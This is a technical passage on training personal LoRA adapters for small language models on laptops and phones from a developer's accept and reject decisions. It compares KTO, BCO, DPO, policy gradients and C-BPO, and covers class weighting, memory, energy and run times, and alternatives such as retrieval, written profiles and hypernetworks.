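The supervised results for summaries match the theory, with training working well when the user edits drafts completely and being nearly useless when they don't. DPO alone did best on emails, but for the thorough user it made summaries worse than no training. Both DPO and the combined loss tended to produce models that repeated text until they reached the length limit, and Misra and colleagues had to cut off the repetitions before scoring. The method in the last row keeps all three trained models and chooses between them during use,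 favouring the one whose output has needed the least editing. It avoided the worst failures, and a laptop could do the same because adapters are small.

These results came from 10,000 email edits and 20,000 summary edits. A developer who rewrites ten drafts every day would need almost three years to produce 10,000 edits. The experiment supports adding the supervised term, but it doesn't show that DPO works with a few hundred pairs.

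### KTO and lone decisions

Kahneman-Tversky optimization, or KTO, needs no pairs. Its name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, give each example one of two losses:

Accepted: L = λ_A [1 − σ(β(s − z))]

Rejected: L = λ_R [1 − σ(β(z − s))]

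The weights λ_A and λ_R are normally 1. The reference point z takes the place of the missing second output. In theory, z is the average log-ratio of the outputs the model being trained would write for the request. Generating new outputs during training is slow, so KTO estimates z from the batch it is already processing. It matches each request with the output from a different one, such as the login request with an edit to a date parser. It then averages the log-ratios of these mismatched outputs and uses zero if the average is negative. If training has made edits in general more probable regardless of the request, z rises too, and the same log-ratio for an accepted edit counts for less.

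Suppose β = 0.1, z = 0.5, and both weights equal 1. Suppose also that training has made one accepted edit about 7.4 times as likely (a log-ratio of 2) and one rejected edit about 2.7 times as likely (a log-ratio of 1).

| Edit | Input to σ | Value of σ | Loss | Effect of a training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, s = 2 | 0.1 × (2 − 0.5) = 0.15 | 0.5374 | 0.4626 | Raises s |
| Rejected, s = 1 | 0.1 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.05 | 0.4875 | 0.5125 | Lowers s |

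The slope of each loss has magnitude βσ(1 − σ), which is about 0.025 in both cases. Raising the accepted edit's log-ratio by 1 would reduce its loss by about 0.025, and lowering the rejected edit's log-ratio by 1 would reduce its loss by about the same amount. The slopes are nearly equal here even though training has moved the accepted edit's log-ratio in the right direction and the rejected edit's in the wrong one.

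The slope of KTO's loss shrinks when the log-ratio is very high or very low. If the accepted edit's log-ratio were −59, the push would be about a hundredth as strong. DPO instead pushes hardest on the pairs that the model ranks most wrongly. KTO therefore limits the damage from a mistaken click that contradicts the rest of the log, but it may also fail to learn an unusual preference that is hard to fit. If this happens, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and more passes through the data.

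Ethayarajh and colleagues also show that DPO can favour the less preferred output when a user is inconsistent. Suppose the developer prefers the short version of an edit 60 percent of the time and the sprawling version 40 percent of the time. With β = 0.1, the ideal DPO model still gives the sprawling version a higher probability if the reference model made it more than (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely as the short one. A ratio of 58 is small for long outputs, because their probabilities are products of hundreds of token probabilities. Here, a KTO step with equal weights raises the probability of the short version relative to the sprawling one. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better when preferences are consistent and have little noise.

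In the KTO paper's experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. Most of the training data came from preference pairs split into separate examples, which is tidier than a real log. The test closest to a real log kept only one output per request, cutting the data by 72 percent. In this test, the KTO model's answers beat the dataset's preferred answers 63 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for DPO trained on all the pairs. The margins of error overlap, so KTO appears to have done about as well as DPO with far less data.

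KTO cannot isolate the part of an edit that caused a rejection. If the developer rejects a correct login fix because the diff also renames a variable, a training step lowers the probability of the whole diff, including the fix. Other examples in the log can offset this only if they contain similar fixes that the developer accepted.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, matters more than any other setting Ethayarajh and colleagues tried. They recommend starting KTO at 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the usual rate for DPO. Backpropagate's default is 10⁻⁶. If the log-ratios of accepted and rejected edits both fall during training, the rate is probably too high.

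KTO has had at least one large trial on live clicks. Luo, Chen and colleagues (*ToolRec*, 2026) used it to train the model that suggests follow-up requests in the phone maker OPPO's assistant, which has more than 150 million monthly users. They chose KTO because live use rarely produces two outputs for the same input. They also gave more weight to clicks from people who seldom click and to missing clicks from people who often do. In tests with live users, this had a higher click-through rate than the alternatives.

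That adjustment would do very little for a single user, because one person has one overall click rate, so every accept would get the same weight, and so would every reject. A local version could use the acceptance rate for each kind of task instead. If the developer accepts nearly all test code but few documentation changes, an accepted documentation change would count for more than accepted test code.

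### Weighting an uneven log

When accepts greatly outnumber rejects, their combined push can drown out the rejects. If n_A and n_R are the numbers of accepts and rejects, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

1 ≤ λ_A n_A / (λ_R n_R) ≤ 1.5

With 970 accepts and 30 rejects, setting λ_A = 1 puts λ_R between 970/45 and 970/30, or 21.6 and 32.3. These are the proportions of Claude Code's permission prompts, which make poor training data anyway, so they illustrate an extreme case. Plans and code completions need milder corrections:

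| Log of 1,000 decisions | Accepts | Rejects | Weight under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts | 970 | 30 | Each reject counts as 21.6 to 32.3 accepts |
| Plans | 610 | 390 | Each reject counts as 1.0 to 1.6 accepts |
| Copilot suggestions | 210 | 790 | Each accept counts as 3.8 to 5.6 rejects |

Backpropagate's tool adjusts the weights automatically from the label counts, using a slightly narrower range with an upper limit of 4/3 instead of 1.5.

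Large weights on rejects give one accidental reject in the first log as much influence as 20 to 30 accepts. They also make training uneven. If each step uses 32 randomly chosen examples, about 38 percent of steps contain no rejects, and the rest get a strong push from one or two. Spreading the rejects evenly across the batches would smooth this out, but the adapter would still have only 30 examples of what the developer dislikes.

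Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the opposite imbalance by discarding up to 90 percent of the accepted examples, leaving one for every ten rejected ones, and a reweighted KTO model still beat DPO. In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) removed accepted and rejected examples in turn, using a type of model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Losing accepted examples hurt much more than losing rejected ones. If that holds for left-to-right models, a log of mostly accepts is less harmful than a log of mostly rejects, provided the accepts are real decisions.

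The recommended range slightly favours accepts because, on most benchmarks, producing good outputs matters more than avoiding bad ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving the rejects more total weight when a bad output does serious harm, as it might with an assistant that edits payroll code.

### BCO and rejects from different kinds of request

Binary classifier optimization, or BCO, treats the adapted model as a classifier that predicts accept or reject from the log-ratio. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, define its losses as

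Accepted: L = −log σ(βs − δ)

Rejected: L = −w(x) log σ(δ − βs)

The shift δ is halfway between the average βs of accepted outputs and the average βs of rejected outputs. In the KTO example, βs was 0.2 for the accepted edit and 0.1 for the rejected one, so δ would be 0.15. Both edits fall on the correct side of δ, whereas under KTO the rejected edit was on the wrong side of the reference point. With w(x) = 1, each edit has a loss of 0.668.

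Jung and colleagues prove that, without the weight w(x), BCO's two losses for a pair always add up to more than the DPO loss, because σ(a)σ(b) is smaller than σ(a + b). In the example, the BCO losses add up to 1.337 and the DPO loss is 0.644. Reducing the BCO total therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, even though the program never compares two outputs directly.

The proof assumes that accepts and rejects come from the same mix of requests. In a real log they often don't. Suppose the developer accepts most of the assistant's Python edits and rejects most of its stylesheet edits. Training could then make stylesheet code less probable in general without learning what was wrong with it. The weight w(x) corrects for this:

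w(x) = p(accept | x) / p(reject | x)

A small classifier estimates the probabilities of acceptance and rejection from the request alone. A reject gets a weight of 4 if 80 percent of requests of that kind end in acceptance, and 0.25 if only 20 percent do. The formula assumes equal numbers of accepts and rejects overall, so with 970 accepts and 30 rejects the program should divide each weight by 970/30.

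To test the correction, Jung and colleagues took accepted answers mostly from one set of tasks and rejected answers mostly from another. When only a quarter of the training data had both kinds of answer for the same request, KTO and uncorrected BCO performed worse than the supervised starting model on the tasks that supplied most of the rejected answers, while full BCO still performed better than that model. In another test that converted helpfulness scores into simulated thumbs up and down, KTO failed to improve a 1.6-billion-parameter model on two of three datasets. This result matters for local adapters because a model of that size is about what a laptop can train.

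The classifier takes little compute to run. Jung and colleagues used a text-embedding model with 137 million parameters to convert each request into a list of numbers, then fitted logistic regressions to those numbers. But the classifier needs examples of both outcomes, and 30 rejects are too few for reliable estimates across many kinds of request. BCO, like DPO, also gives the most weight to the examples the model fits worst, so it has less protection than KTO against mistaken clicks.

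### Policy gradients and a reward for each decision

A policy gradient method gives every action a numerical reward and makes high-reward actions more probable. Jain gives the rule that Cursor uses for its code-completion model. The direction of each update is the average of

R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x)

over outputs y that the current model wrote. The symbol ∇ log π(y|x) is the change in the weights that would most quickly raise the output's probability. A positive reward moves the weights in that direction and a negative reward moves them the opposite way.

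This method can also teach the assistant to stay silent, because silence is an action with its own reward. Cursor's simplified rewards of 0.75, −0.25 and 0 set the threshold for showing a suggestion at a 25 percent chance of acceptance. For any other threshold t, the reward is 1 − t for an accept and −t for a reject. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion then earns the following on average, which is positive only when p is above t:

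p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t

The threshold t depends on how much time suggestions save or waste. If an accepted suggestion saves g seconds and a rejected one wastes c seconds, showing a suggestion saves time on average when pg > (1 − p)c, or p > c/(g + c). Cursor's 25 percent threshold would suit suggestions that save three times as much time when accepted as they waste when rejected. If the two times were equal, t would be 50 percent.

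Cursor's actual reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and on whether the model can jump to another place in the code and suggest more. A reward like this reinforces any accepted suggestion, even one that isn't useful.

The update rule holds only for outputs from the current model, because it averages over what that model would write. After one update, the old suggestions come from a slightly different model. A program can correct for this by multiplying each reward by the suggestion's new probability divided by its old one, but for a 200-token edit that ratio can easily reach 9. A few examples would then dominate the update. Cursor avoids the problem by gathering fresh data from at least 25 million requests for every update. With nightly updates, a developer who makes 40 decisions a day would supply too few for each one to distinguish an acceptance rate of 45 percent from one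 of 55 percent.

One compromise is clipping, which limits how much the objective can improve when an output's probability moves away from its original value. Ethayarajh and colleagues used it to train on a fixed set of old outputs with rewards of +1 and −1. This matched DPO on every model they tried except the largest, which had 30 billion parameters, but the results depended heavily on the settings. KTO also trains on old decisions and needs less tuning.

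If the developer mainly wants fewer interruptions, a separate filter is simpler than retraining the model. Jain describes one that Parth Thakkar found in GitHub Copilot in 2022. It was a logistic regression with 11 inputs, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed no suggestion when the score fell below 15 percent. A laptop could fit such a filter to a few hundred decisions and set the cutoff at t, without changing the model's output.

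### Using other people's text as rejections

Many users have plenty of their own writing on the computer but few rejections. C-BPO, which Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, introduced in May 2026, fills the gap with other people's writing. It treats the user's own texts as accepted outputs and a random sample of other users' texts as rejected ones. Applied naively, this would teach the adapter to avoid good writing that everyone has in common, such as a clear headline. C-BPO therefore subtracts an estimate of the overlap:

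L = P + max(0, N_others − αN_user) / (1 − α)

P is the average loss from treating the user's texts as accepted. N_others is the average loss from treating the others' texts as rejected, and N_user is the average loss from treating the user's texts as rejected. Before training, a classifier calculates the setting α, an estimate of how much the others' texts resemble the user's.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on five writing tasks, starting from an adapter already trained on the task with other people's data. The scores below are ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, which measure how closely the words and their order match what the user wrote. Higher scores are better.

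| Task | Supervised, per user | DPO | KTO | BCO | C-BPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.378 / 0.218 | 0.392 / 0.239 | 0.370 / 0.229 | 0.373 / 0.231 | 0.398 / 0.269 |
| Reviews | 0.319 / 0.134 | 0.335 / 0.146 | 0.298 / 0.126 | 0.315 / 0.132 | 0.353 / 0.154 |
| Forum posts | 0.278 / 0.112 | 0.281 / 0.120 | 0.269 / 0.109 | 0.272 / 0.112 | 0.291 / 0.118 |
| News headlines | 0.203 / 0.182 | 0.205 / 0.184 | 0.191 / 0.173 | 0.197 / 0.179 | 0.215 / 0.198 |
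| Paper titles | 0.510 / 0.454 | 0.519 / 0.461 | 0.491 / 0.431 | 0.507 / 0.443 | 0.539 / 0.481 |

C-BPO had the best score in nine of the ten comparisons. Plain KTO did worse than supervised training in nine, and plain BCO did worse in eight and tied in one. On headlines and titles, KTO scored below the shared adapter it started from, which had ROUGE-1 scores of 0.200 and 0.514.

This result is a warning about bad negative examples more than about KTO and BCO. Another person's headline may be excellent, and it was written for a different request. A real rejection applies to the assistant's output for the developer's own request, so the label contains more information. Accepted and rejected examples can still overlap, since a rejected diff may contain mostly good code, and the overlap may grow as the adapter improves and its rejected edits become more like the accepted ones. The experiment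 can't show how large this problem would be with real rejections.

KTO and BCO also used a lower learning rate (10⁻⁶) than supervised training (10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴). This is one-fifth of the rate Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO, so some of KTO's shortfall may come from undertraining. That can't be the whole explanation, because C-BPO used the same rate and undertraining wouldn't push a model below its starting point.

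C-BPO needs other users' texts, which a local system lacks, and Ma and colleagues list on-device personalization as a setting where this could rule the method out. A vendor could ship the assistant with a public sample of other people's code or writing. The sample could be small, because the main experiments used only as many outside texts as the user had. The correction might also work with ignored suggestions, which, like other people's texts, include both good and bad outputs. Ma and colleagues report no test of either idea.

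The DPO column is more directly useful. Its method, CoPE, builds pairs by generating a worse alternative to each text the user wrote. It beat supervised training in all ten comparisons without using other people's texts as negatives. A laptop could do something similar by pairing the developer's committed code with the assistant's new attempt at the same request. The new attempt might be just as good, so the program would have to discard close matches.

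### Matching the objective to the log

At 40 decisions a day, the developer has about 800 after a month of working days, and perhaps 100 of them form trustworthy pairs. KTO can use the whole log, because the program can split each pair into one accept and one reject. Supervised training on the rewritten edits is a sensible second candidate because it often beat KTO in Ma and colleagues' tests. Training an adapter with each method and comparing the two on decisions kept out of training is safer than choosing from published results.

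The amounts below are rough judgements. Average histories in Ma and colleagues' experiments ranged from about 260 to 1,300 texts per user, and there is little evidence that training on fewer works.

| What the log contains | Rough amount | Objective | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted decisions of any kind | Under 250 | None yet; use stored notes | Fitting a few accidents |
| Outputs the user wrote or rewrote | 250 or more | Supervised training | Copying half-finished corrections |
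| Better and worse outputs for the same request | 250 pairs or more | DPO plus a supervised term | Repetitive text |
| Separate accepts and rejects from similar requests | Several hundred, with at least 50 of each | KTO with balanced weights | Mistaken clicks on the rarer side |
| Separate accepts and rejects from different kinds of request | Several hundred, with at least 100 of each | BCO with request weights | Unreliable weights |
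| Clicks on suggestions, where the aim is fewer interruptions | A few hundred | A separate filter with threshold t | Hiding useful suggestions |
| Fresh decisions on the current model's outputs | Millions, from many users | Policy gradient | Out of reach for one user |

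## Running the training on a laptop or phone, and when not to train

After a month of work, the developer has made about 800 decisions that can be used to train an adapter for a base model of roughly 2 billion weights. An ordinary laptop can run this training, and so can some recent phones, though a phone may need most of the night. Whether the training is worthwhile is less clear, because a short written list of preferences might give much of the same benefit with almost no added time or energy. The time and energy figures below come from real devices, but the quality figures come from benchmark histories, such as product reviews and film tags, rather than from accept and reject decisions.

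### What has to fit in memory

The frozen weights usually use the most memory. Training also needs memory for the adapter, a gradient and two optimizer values per adapter weight, and activations, the intermediate results that each layer produces while processing an example. The program reuses the activations in the backward pass, when it calculates gradients from the last layer to the first.

The estimate below is for a 2-billion-weight model and a 1,024-token example. It assumes an adapter with 17.4 million numbers, the same size as Chen and colleagues' adapter for Qwen3-1.7B. It also assumes that each number takes 32 bits during training, so the adapter takes up twice its stored size of 35 megabytes.

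| Item | Calculation | 16-bit base | 8-bit base | 4-bit base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 2 billion × 2, 1.06 or 0.56 bytes | 4.0 GB | 2.1 GB | 1.1 GB |
| Adapter | 17.4 million × 4 bytes | 0.07 GB | 0.07 GB | 0.07 GB |
| Gradients | 17.4 million × 4 bytes | 0.07 GB | 0.07 GB | 0.07 GB |
| Optimizer values | 17.4 million × 2 × 4 bytes | 0.14 GB | 0.14 GB | 0.14 GB |
| Activations and working space | Estimated from a 3-billion-weight model | about 2 GB | about 2 GB | about 2 GB |
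| Total | | about 6.3 GB | about 4.4 GB | about 3.4 GB |

The 8-bit and 4-bit columns are for quantized models, which store each weight as a small whole number. Each group of weights also needs a stored scaling factor, so the average is slightly more than 8 or 4 bits per weight.

Activation memory is the least certain item. Geyko and colleagues measured a peak of 4.1 GB on an iPhone 17 Pro when they trained a 3-billion-weight model at 4 bits on 1,024-token examples. The weights take up about 1.7 GB of that, leaving 2.4 GB for nearly everything else. They limited the peak with gradient checkpointing, which saves only the input to each layer and recalculates the other activations during the backward pass. Without checkpointing, training needed 4.7 GB for 256 tokens, and the phone shut the program down at 512. Checkpointing slowed training by 15 to 23 percent.

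Long prompts are a bigger problem for the developer than the size of the model, because a request that includes a source file can easily reach 4,096 tokens. In Geyko and colleagues' measurements, going from 512 to 1,024 tokens added almost 1 GB of memory use. If memory kept growing at that rate, a 4,096-token example would need nearly 10 GB. iOS stops any app that uses more than about 6 GB, so the developer would have to shorten the prompts to train on a phone.

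*First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to save memory by calculating scores for possible next tokens only where the example has an answer to learn from. The paper's main model has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, so storing a 32-bit score for each token at 1,024 positions would take 1 GB. Storing scores only for a 200-token edit would take 0.2 GB.

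Quantization can also damage training. Zheng and colleagues compared adapter gradients calculated from quantized weights with those calculated at full precision. For Qwen3.5-4B, the error was 9 percent with 16-bit weights, 19 percent with 8-bit weights and 98 percent with 4-bit weights. Much of this model consists of recurrent layers, which carry a rounding error forward to every later token. Keeping those layers at 16 bits and the rest at 8 reduced the error to 10 percent. But Geyko and colleagues trained a different model at 4 bits and got useful adapters, so a 4-bit base needs to be tested for each model.

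*MobileFineTuner* (2025), which presents a training engine for Android phones, gives a rule of thumb that training every weight takes 16 GB of memory per billion weights, or 32 GB for the developer's model. By contrast, in *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation for Fine-Tuning LLMs on Resource-Constrained Mobile Devices*, Song and Tang (2025) trained models of up to 4 billion weights in less than 1 GB on an iPhone 15 Pro Max. According to Geyko and colleagues, Song and Tang did this by loading weights only when needed, and timed single training steps on 256 tokens rather than complete runs.

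Some methods skip the backward pass and estimate gradients by changing the weights slightly and running the model forward again. Song and Tang estimate that this takes 10 to 100 times as many steps as ordinary training. In Zheng and colleagues' film-tagging test with a 2-billion-weight model, one such method reached 38 percent accuracy at best, compared with 59 percent for ordinary training and 32 percent for the untrained model.

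### The reference model without a second copy

*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, 2026) lists the memory for a separate reference model among DPO's drawbacks. With a 16-bit base model, a second copy would add 4 GB to the memory the developer needs.

The developer's program avoids the copy by switching off the adapter, which leaves the BA term out of each adapted matrix. The run without BA needs no gradients, so the program can discard each layer's activations as it goes. If the program has merged BA into W to speed up the assistant, it must restore the original weights before switching the adapter off.

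Running the reference model adds about a third to each training step on the iPhone, because it requires an extra forward pass and the backward pass takes about twice as long as the forward pass. But the reference model never changes, so the program can calculate each edit's reference log-probability once and store it, which means storing 800 numbers for 800 decisions.

KTO estimates its reference point by pairing requests with outputs from other examples. Phone training usually processes one example at a time to save memory, so there is no other output to pair with the request. The program can instead calculate the reference point separately before each step, using only forward passes. If nothing is stored in advance, a KTO step then takes about twice as long as a supervised step on an example of the same length.

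When training continues from last week's adapter, the program also has to choose a reference. Using last week's adapter would need only another 35 megabytes, but each run would then measure only the change since the previous update. Ten updates that each raised a typical edit's log-ratio by 0.5 could raise it by 5 in total, making the edit about 150 times as likely as under the base model, without a large change appearing in any single run. Keeping the base model as the reference makes the total drift visible.

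### Settings for a few hundred decisions

Two phone studies from October 2026 published their full settings for supervised training. The last column is a suggested starting point for the developer's log, based partly on those settings and partly on the small amount of data.

| Setting | Geyko and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues, nightly update | Starting point with KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 8, on two matrices per layer | 16, on all main matrices | 8 |
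| Learning rate | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Passes through the data (epochs) | 3 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Examples per step (batch size) | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| Older examples | Whole history, from a new adapter | None reported | At least as many as new ones |

The main reason to keep the rank low is to avoid overfitting, which means learning the accidents in the training data instead of the habits behind them. An adapter with 17.4 million adjustable numbers has more than 20,000 for each of the developer's 800 decisions, so it can memorise them. Speed matters less. Raising the rank from 8 to 32 slowed Geyko and colleagues' training by only 8 to 10 percent, because at least 93 percent of each step is spent on the frozen model.

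Adapting fewer layers saves more time, because the backward pass can stop at the first adapted layer. When Geyko and colleagues adapted only the last 24 of 36 layers, training ran 34 to 45 percent faster. On film tagging, this kept 91 percent of the accuracy gain across all test questions, but only 66 percent of the average gain per user.

Preference tuning needs a lower learning rate than supervised training. Feng and Pilanci put the usual DPO rate at about a tenth of the supervised rate. The KTO rate in the table is the one Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend, but a higher and a lower rate are also worth trying.

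More passes give each mistaken click more influence. If the program weights each reject as 30 accepts and makes eight passes, one accidental reject has the weight of 240 accepts seen once. Averaging the gradients from 16 examples before each update to the adapter reduces this influence, because a single bad label then can't determine the update's direction by itself. The program can process the examples one at a time and add up their gradients, so a larger batch needs hardly any extra memory.

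Mixing in older examples protects against forgetting. If the developer spends a week on a large refactoring and accepts dozens of sweeping edits, an adapter trained only on that week would start proposing sweeping edits everywhere. If half of each batch comes from earlier months, the training data still includes the developer's usual short edits. Training a new adapter on the whole log each time is safer still, but the compute required grows with the log.

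A program can detect overfitting by holding out about 10 percent of recent decisions and measuring the loss on them after each training pass. The adapter is overfitting if the loss keeps falling on the training examples but rises on the held-out ones. Another sign is that it copies variable names or comments from logged edits into unrelated files. Signs of forgetting are falling log-ratios on older accepted edits, or generated code that no longer runs when requests differ from those in the log.

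However, a falling loss on held-out examples doesn't guarantee better output. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper, compares ways to personalize small models. In one test on product reviews, training a separate adapter for each user reduced the loss on new reviews for every user, but made the generated reviews more like the user's own for only 60 percent of users. Training can also make an existing adapter worse, as KTO did on headlines in Ma and colleagues' experiments.

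### What measured runs cost

Token counts in the table below include every pass through the data. The Tether rows come from *An Edge-First Generalized LLM LoRA Fine-Tuning Framework for Heterogeneous GPUs* (2025), in which the company Tether presents software that adds LoRA training to llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models on ordinary computers.

| Device and base model | Training | Time | Energy |
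|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 17 Pro, 3 billion weights (Geyko and colleagues) | 405 reviews, 0.64 million tokens | 1.7 hours | 26 kJ, 47% of a charge |
| Same | 550 reviews, 1.11 million tokens | 3.1 hours | 44 kJ, 80% of a charge |
| Same, plugged in | 987 reviews, 2.35 million tokens | 7.2 hours | More than a full charge |
| OnePlus 15, 4 billion weights, external cooler (Zheng and colleagues) | 882 examples, 1.48 million tokens | 8.1 hours | About 340 kJ, estimated |
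| Same, no cooler | Part of that run, 0.31 million tokens | 3.2 hours | Not reported |
| Desktop, Nvidia RTX 4090, 1.7 billion weights (Tether) | 8 passes | 45 minutes | Not reported |
| Laptop, Apple M3 Pro (Tether) | 8 passes | 5.3 hours | Not reported |
| Phone, Adreno 830 (Tether) | 8 passes | 13 hours | Not reported |
| Phone, Mali G715 (Tether) | 8 passes | 61 hours | Not reported |

On the iPhone, each token took about 0.011 seconds and 0.04 joules, so a program can predict a run's time and energy use by counting tokens. If each of the developer's 800 decisions takes up 1,000 tokens, three passes through the log would take 7.5 hours and 96 kilojoules on that phone, and KTO would roughly double both. A run on 150 new decisions and 150 older ones would take just under 3 hours with supervised training or 6 with KTO. These figures are rough because Geyko, Zheng and Tether all timed supervised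 training.

The energy estimate for the OnePlus 15 is Zheng and colleagues' measured 0.2275 joules per token multiplied by the number of tokens in the run. That is about six full charges of the iPhone's battery, so the phone has to be plugged in. Zheng and colleagues used a larger model and an adapter that covered many more matrices, which may explain part of the difference from the iPhone. Without the cooler, training ran at 27 tokens per second, so the full nightly update would take about 15 hours and wouldn't finish overnight.

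Training on a laptop probably takes less time with a good program than Tether's figure suggests. Tether's timings seem to be for a set of 297 short biomedical questions, because the 21 seconds per step it published for the Adreno 830 would add up to roughly its stated time per pass. If so, the M3 Pro took about 8 seconds per question. The iPhone, with newer hardware and Apple's own training software, processed tokens more than five times as fast as the M3 Pro on a model nearly twice the size.

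Different software can make training much faster on the same device. Zheng and colleagues ran a later version of Tether's software on their two phones and found that their own system, which uses the phone's neural processor instead of its graphics chip, was 13 and 19 times as fast. Geyko and colleagues found a faulty, unused routine for the backward pass in Apple's software, and repairing it cut a 2.55-hour run to 1.74 hours.

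SoulMate, the research chip that trains on accepted and rejected responses, could use far less power. KAIST's *World's First SoulMate AI Semiconductor* gives a figure of 9.8 milliwatts, while Cohen reports that the complete system runs within 180.5 milliwatts. Cohen also reports that in preference tuning, the accepted and rejected responses in a pair often share more than 70 percent of their content, and that processing the shared part twice accounted for 73 percent of the energy used in training. The chip detects the overlap and avoids much of the repeated work. Neither source reports how long a training run takes or how much energy it uses in total, so the chip's energy use can't be compared with that of the phones.

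### When to start a run

Training should start when the device is plugged in and idle and the log has enough new decisions. It can be spread over several sessions. Zheng and colleagues' program saves its state after every change to the adapter, stops when the user needs the phone, and later resumes from there. Interrupted runs produced exactly the same adapter as uninterrupted ones. The program also pauses when the battery reaches 40°C and resumes once the battery has cooled to 38°C and the phone reports no more than light heating.

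Pausing limits heat but doesn't make training faster. The iPhone lost about half its speed within the first half hour. Geyko and colleagues tried three schedules of rests to recover the lost speed, but each completed less work per hour than continuous training. Because of the slowdown, a time estimate based on the first few minutes will be about half the actual time.

Overnight training is harder on an iPhone than on a laptop. On the iPhone that Geyko and colleagues used, iOS did not let background apps use the graphics chip, so the training app had to stay open with the screen on. Android lets training continue in the background.

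When to train should depend more on the number of new decisions than on the time of day. At 40 decisions a day, a nightly run has too few new ones to show whether the adapter improved. Waiting for about 150 would mean one run every four working days. The first adapter benefits from a larger set of decisions. In Geyko and colleagues' film-tagging test, users with fewer than 100 records gained 0 to 4 points on average from a personal adapter, while the eight users with 100 or more gained 17.

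### Retrieved examples and written profiles

Retrieval finds the past requests most similar to the current one and adds them to the prompt. It needs no training and can use a decision made a minute ago, but every request becomes longer and slower to process.

A personal adapter usually scores higher than retrieval when the user has a long history. Samsung researchers compared the two in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026), using a 7-billion-weight model already trained on each task with other people's data. In the table, "private adapter" means a separate LoRA for each user, and LINEUP is the researchers' own method.

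| Task and measure | Shared model | With retrieval | Private adapter | LINEUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film tags, accuracy | 0.470 | 0.552 | 0.619 | 0.645 |
| News categories, accuracy | 0.783 | 0.817 | 0.801 | 0.822 |
| Product ratings, average error (lower is better) | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.181 | 0.152 |
| Headlines, ROUGE-1 | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.216 | 0.222 |
| Paper titles, ROUGE-1 | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.564 |
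| Tweets, ROUGE-1 | 0.520 | 0.561 | 0.564 | 0.594 |

The private adapter beat retrieval on five of the six tasks, though only barely on tweets. Geyko and colleagues found smaller benefits with their 3-billion-weight model. Adding a personal adapter raised film-tagging accuracy from 0.361 to 0.488, but news categorization only from 0.805 to 0.811. It slightly lowered the scores for tweets and paper titles. The film result reflects personal habits, because an adapter trained on someone else's history gained only 1.2 points, compared with 12.7 for one trained on the user's own.

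Small models don't always benefit from examples in the prompt. When Augenstein and colleagues gave a 2-billion-weight model up to eight of a user's past reviews, its ROUGE-1 score fell from 22.1 to 10.7. Those examples were a fixed set rather than the most relevant ones, and the task was to write a long review. On shorter tasks, retrieval helped Geyko and colleagues' model even without an adapter. Retrieval could easily help or hurt the model on the developer's laptop, so it needs testing too.

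A written profile, such as the developer's one-line note about short edits, needs the fewest resources of any method but has the least evidence here, because none of these three studies included one. The note takes about a dozen tokens and works from the first day. A profile can't easily capture habits the developer has never put into words, such as how much explanation a comment should have, and a small model may fail to follow some of its lines.

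### Generating an adapter in one forward pass

A hypernetwork is a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. Augenstein and colleagues trained one to produce a LoRA adapter for a user from eight examples of their writing, with no training on the device.

A small adapter turns the base model into a text encoder, which encodes the examples. The program averages the results into a list of numbers that describes the user. Small two-layer networks then convert the list into the A and B matrices for each adapted part of the model. For a 1-billion-weight model and a rank-4 adapter, all this adds 14 million numbers to the download, and the device can delete them once it has produced the matrices. Training the hypernetwork takes the most compute, but a company does this only once, on data from many other users.

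On product reviews with that model, the generated adapters averaged a ROUGE-1 score of 34.1, compared with 33.3 for adapters trained separately for each user on the same eight examples and 33.1 for a single adapter shared by everyone. The generated adapters scored higher than the shared one for 77 percent of users. When Augenstein and colleagues gave the hypernetwork another person's examples, the score dropped to 31.9, so the hypernetwork was using the personal information.

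The comparison puts training at a disadvantage because the trained adapters had only eight examples and two training steps. It shows which method works better for a new user, but not for a developer with 800 decisions. The hypernetwork also learns only from examples of what the user wants, so it can't use rejects. Augenstein and colleagues expect it to work poorly for people with unusual tastes, because it relies on their resemblance to the users it was trained on. They think only training would help such people much. They also call training on phones computationally infeasible, but the two October studies have since disproved this for models of 3 and 4 billion weights.

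### How much of an adapter is personal

Sui and colleagues asked how much of what a private adapter learns is specific to its user. They trained a separate adapter for each user and looked for directions of change that recurred across users. On four tasks, 32 directions found in one group of users accounted for 54 to 68 percent of the changes in other users' adapters, measured by their squared size. The same number of random directions would account for less than 1 percent. Each private adapter therefore uses much of its capacity to relearn what other users' adapters also contain.

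In LINEUP, a company trains a shared bank of 32 small adapters, each of rank 4, once on many users' data. The method uses a user's history to select candidates from the bank, and uses each new request to determine how to combine four of them. The only training for each user adjusts eight numbers that control a further correction inside the model, while the private adapters in the comparison had 4.19 million each.

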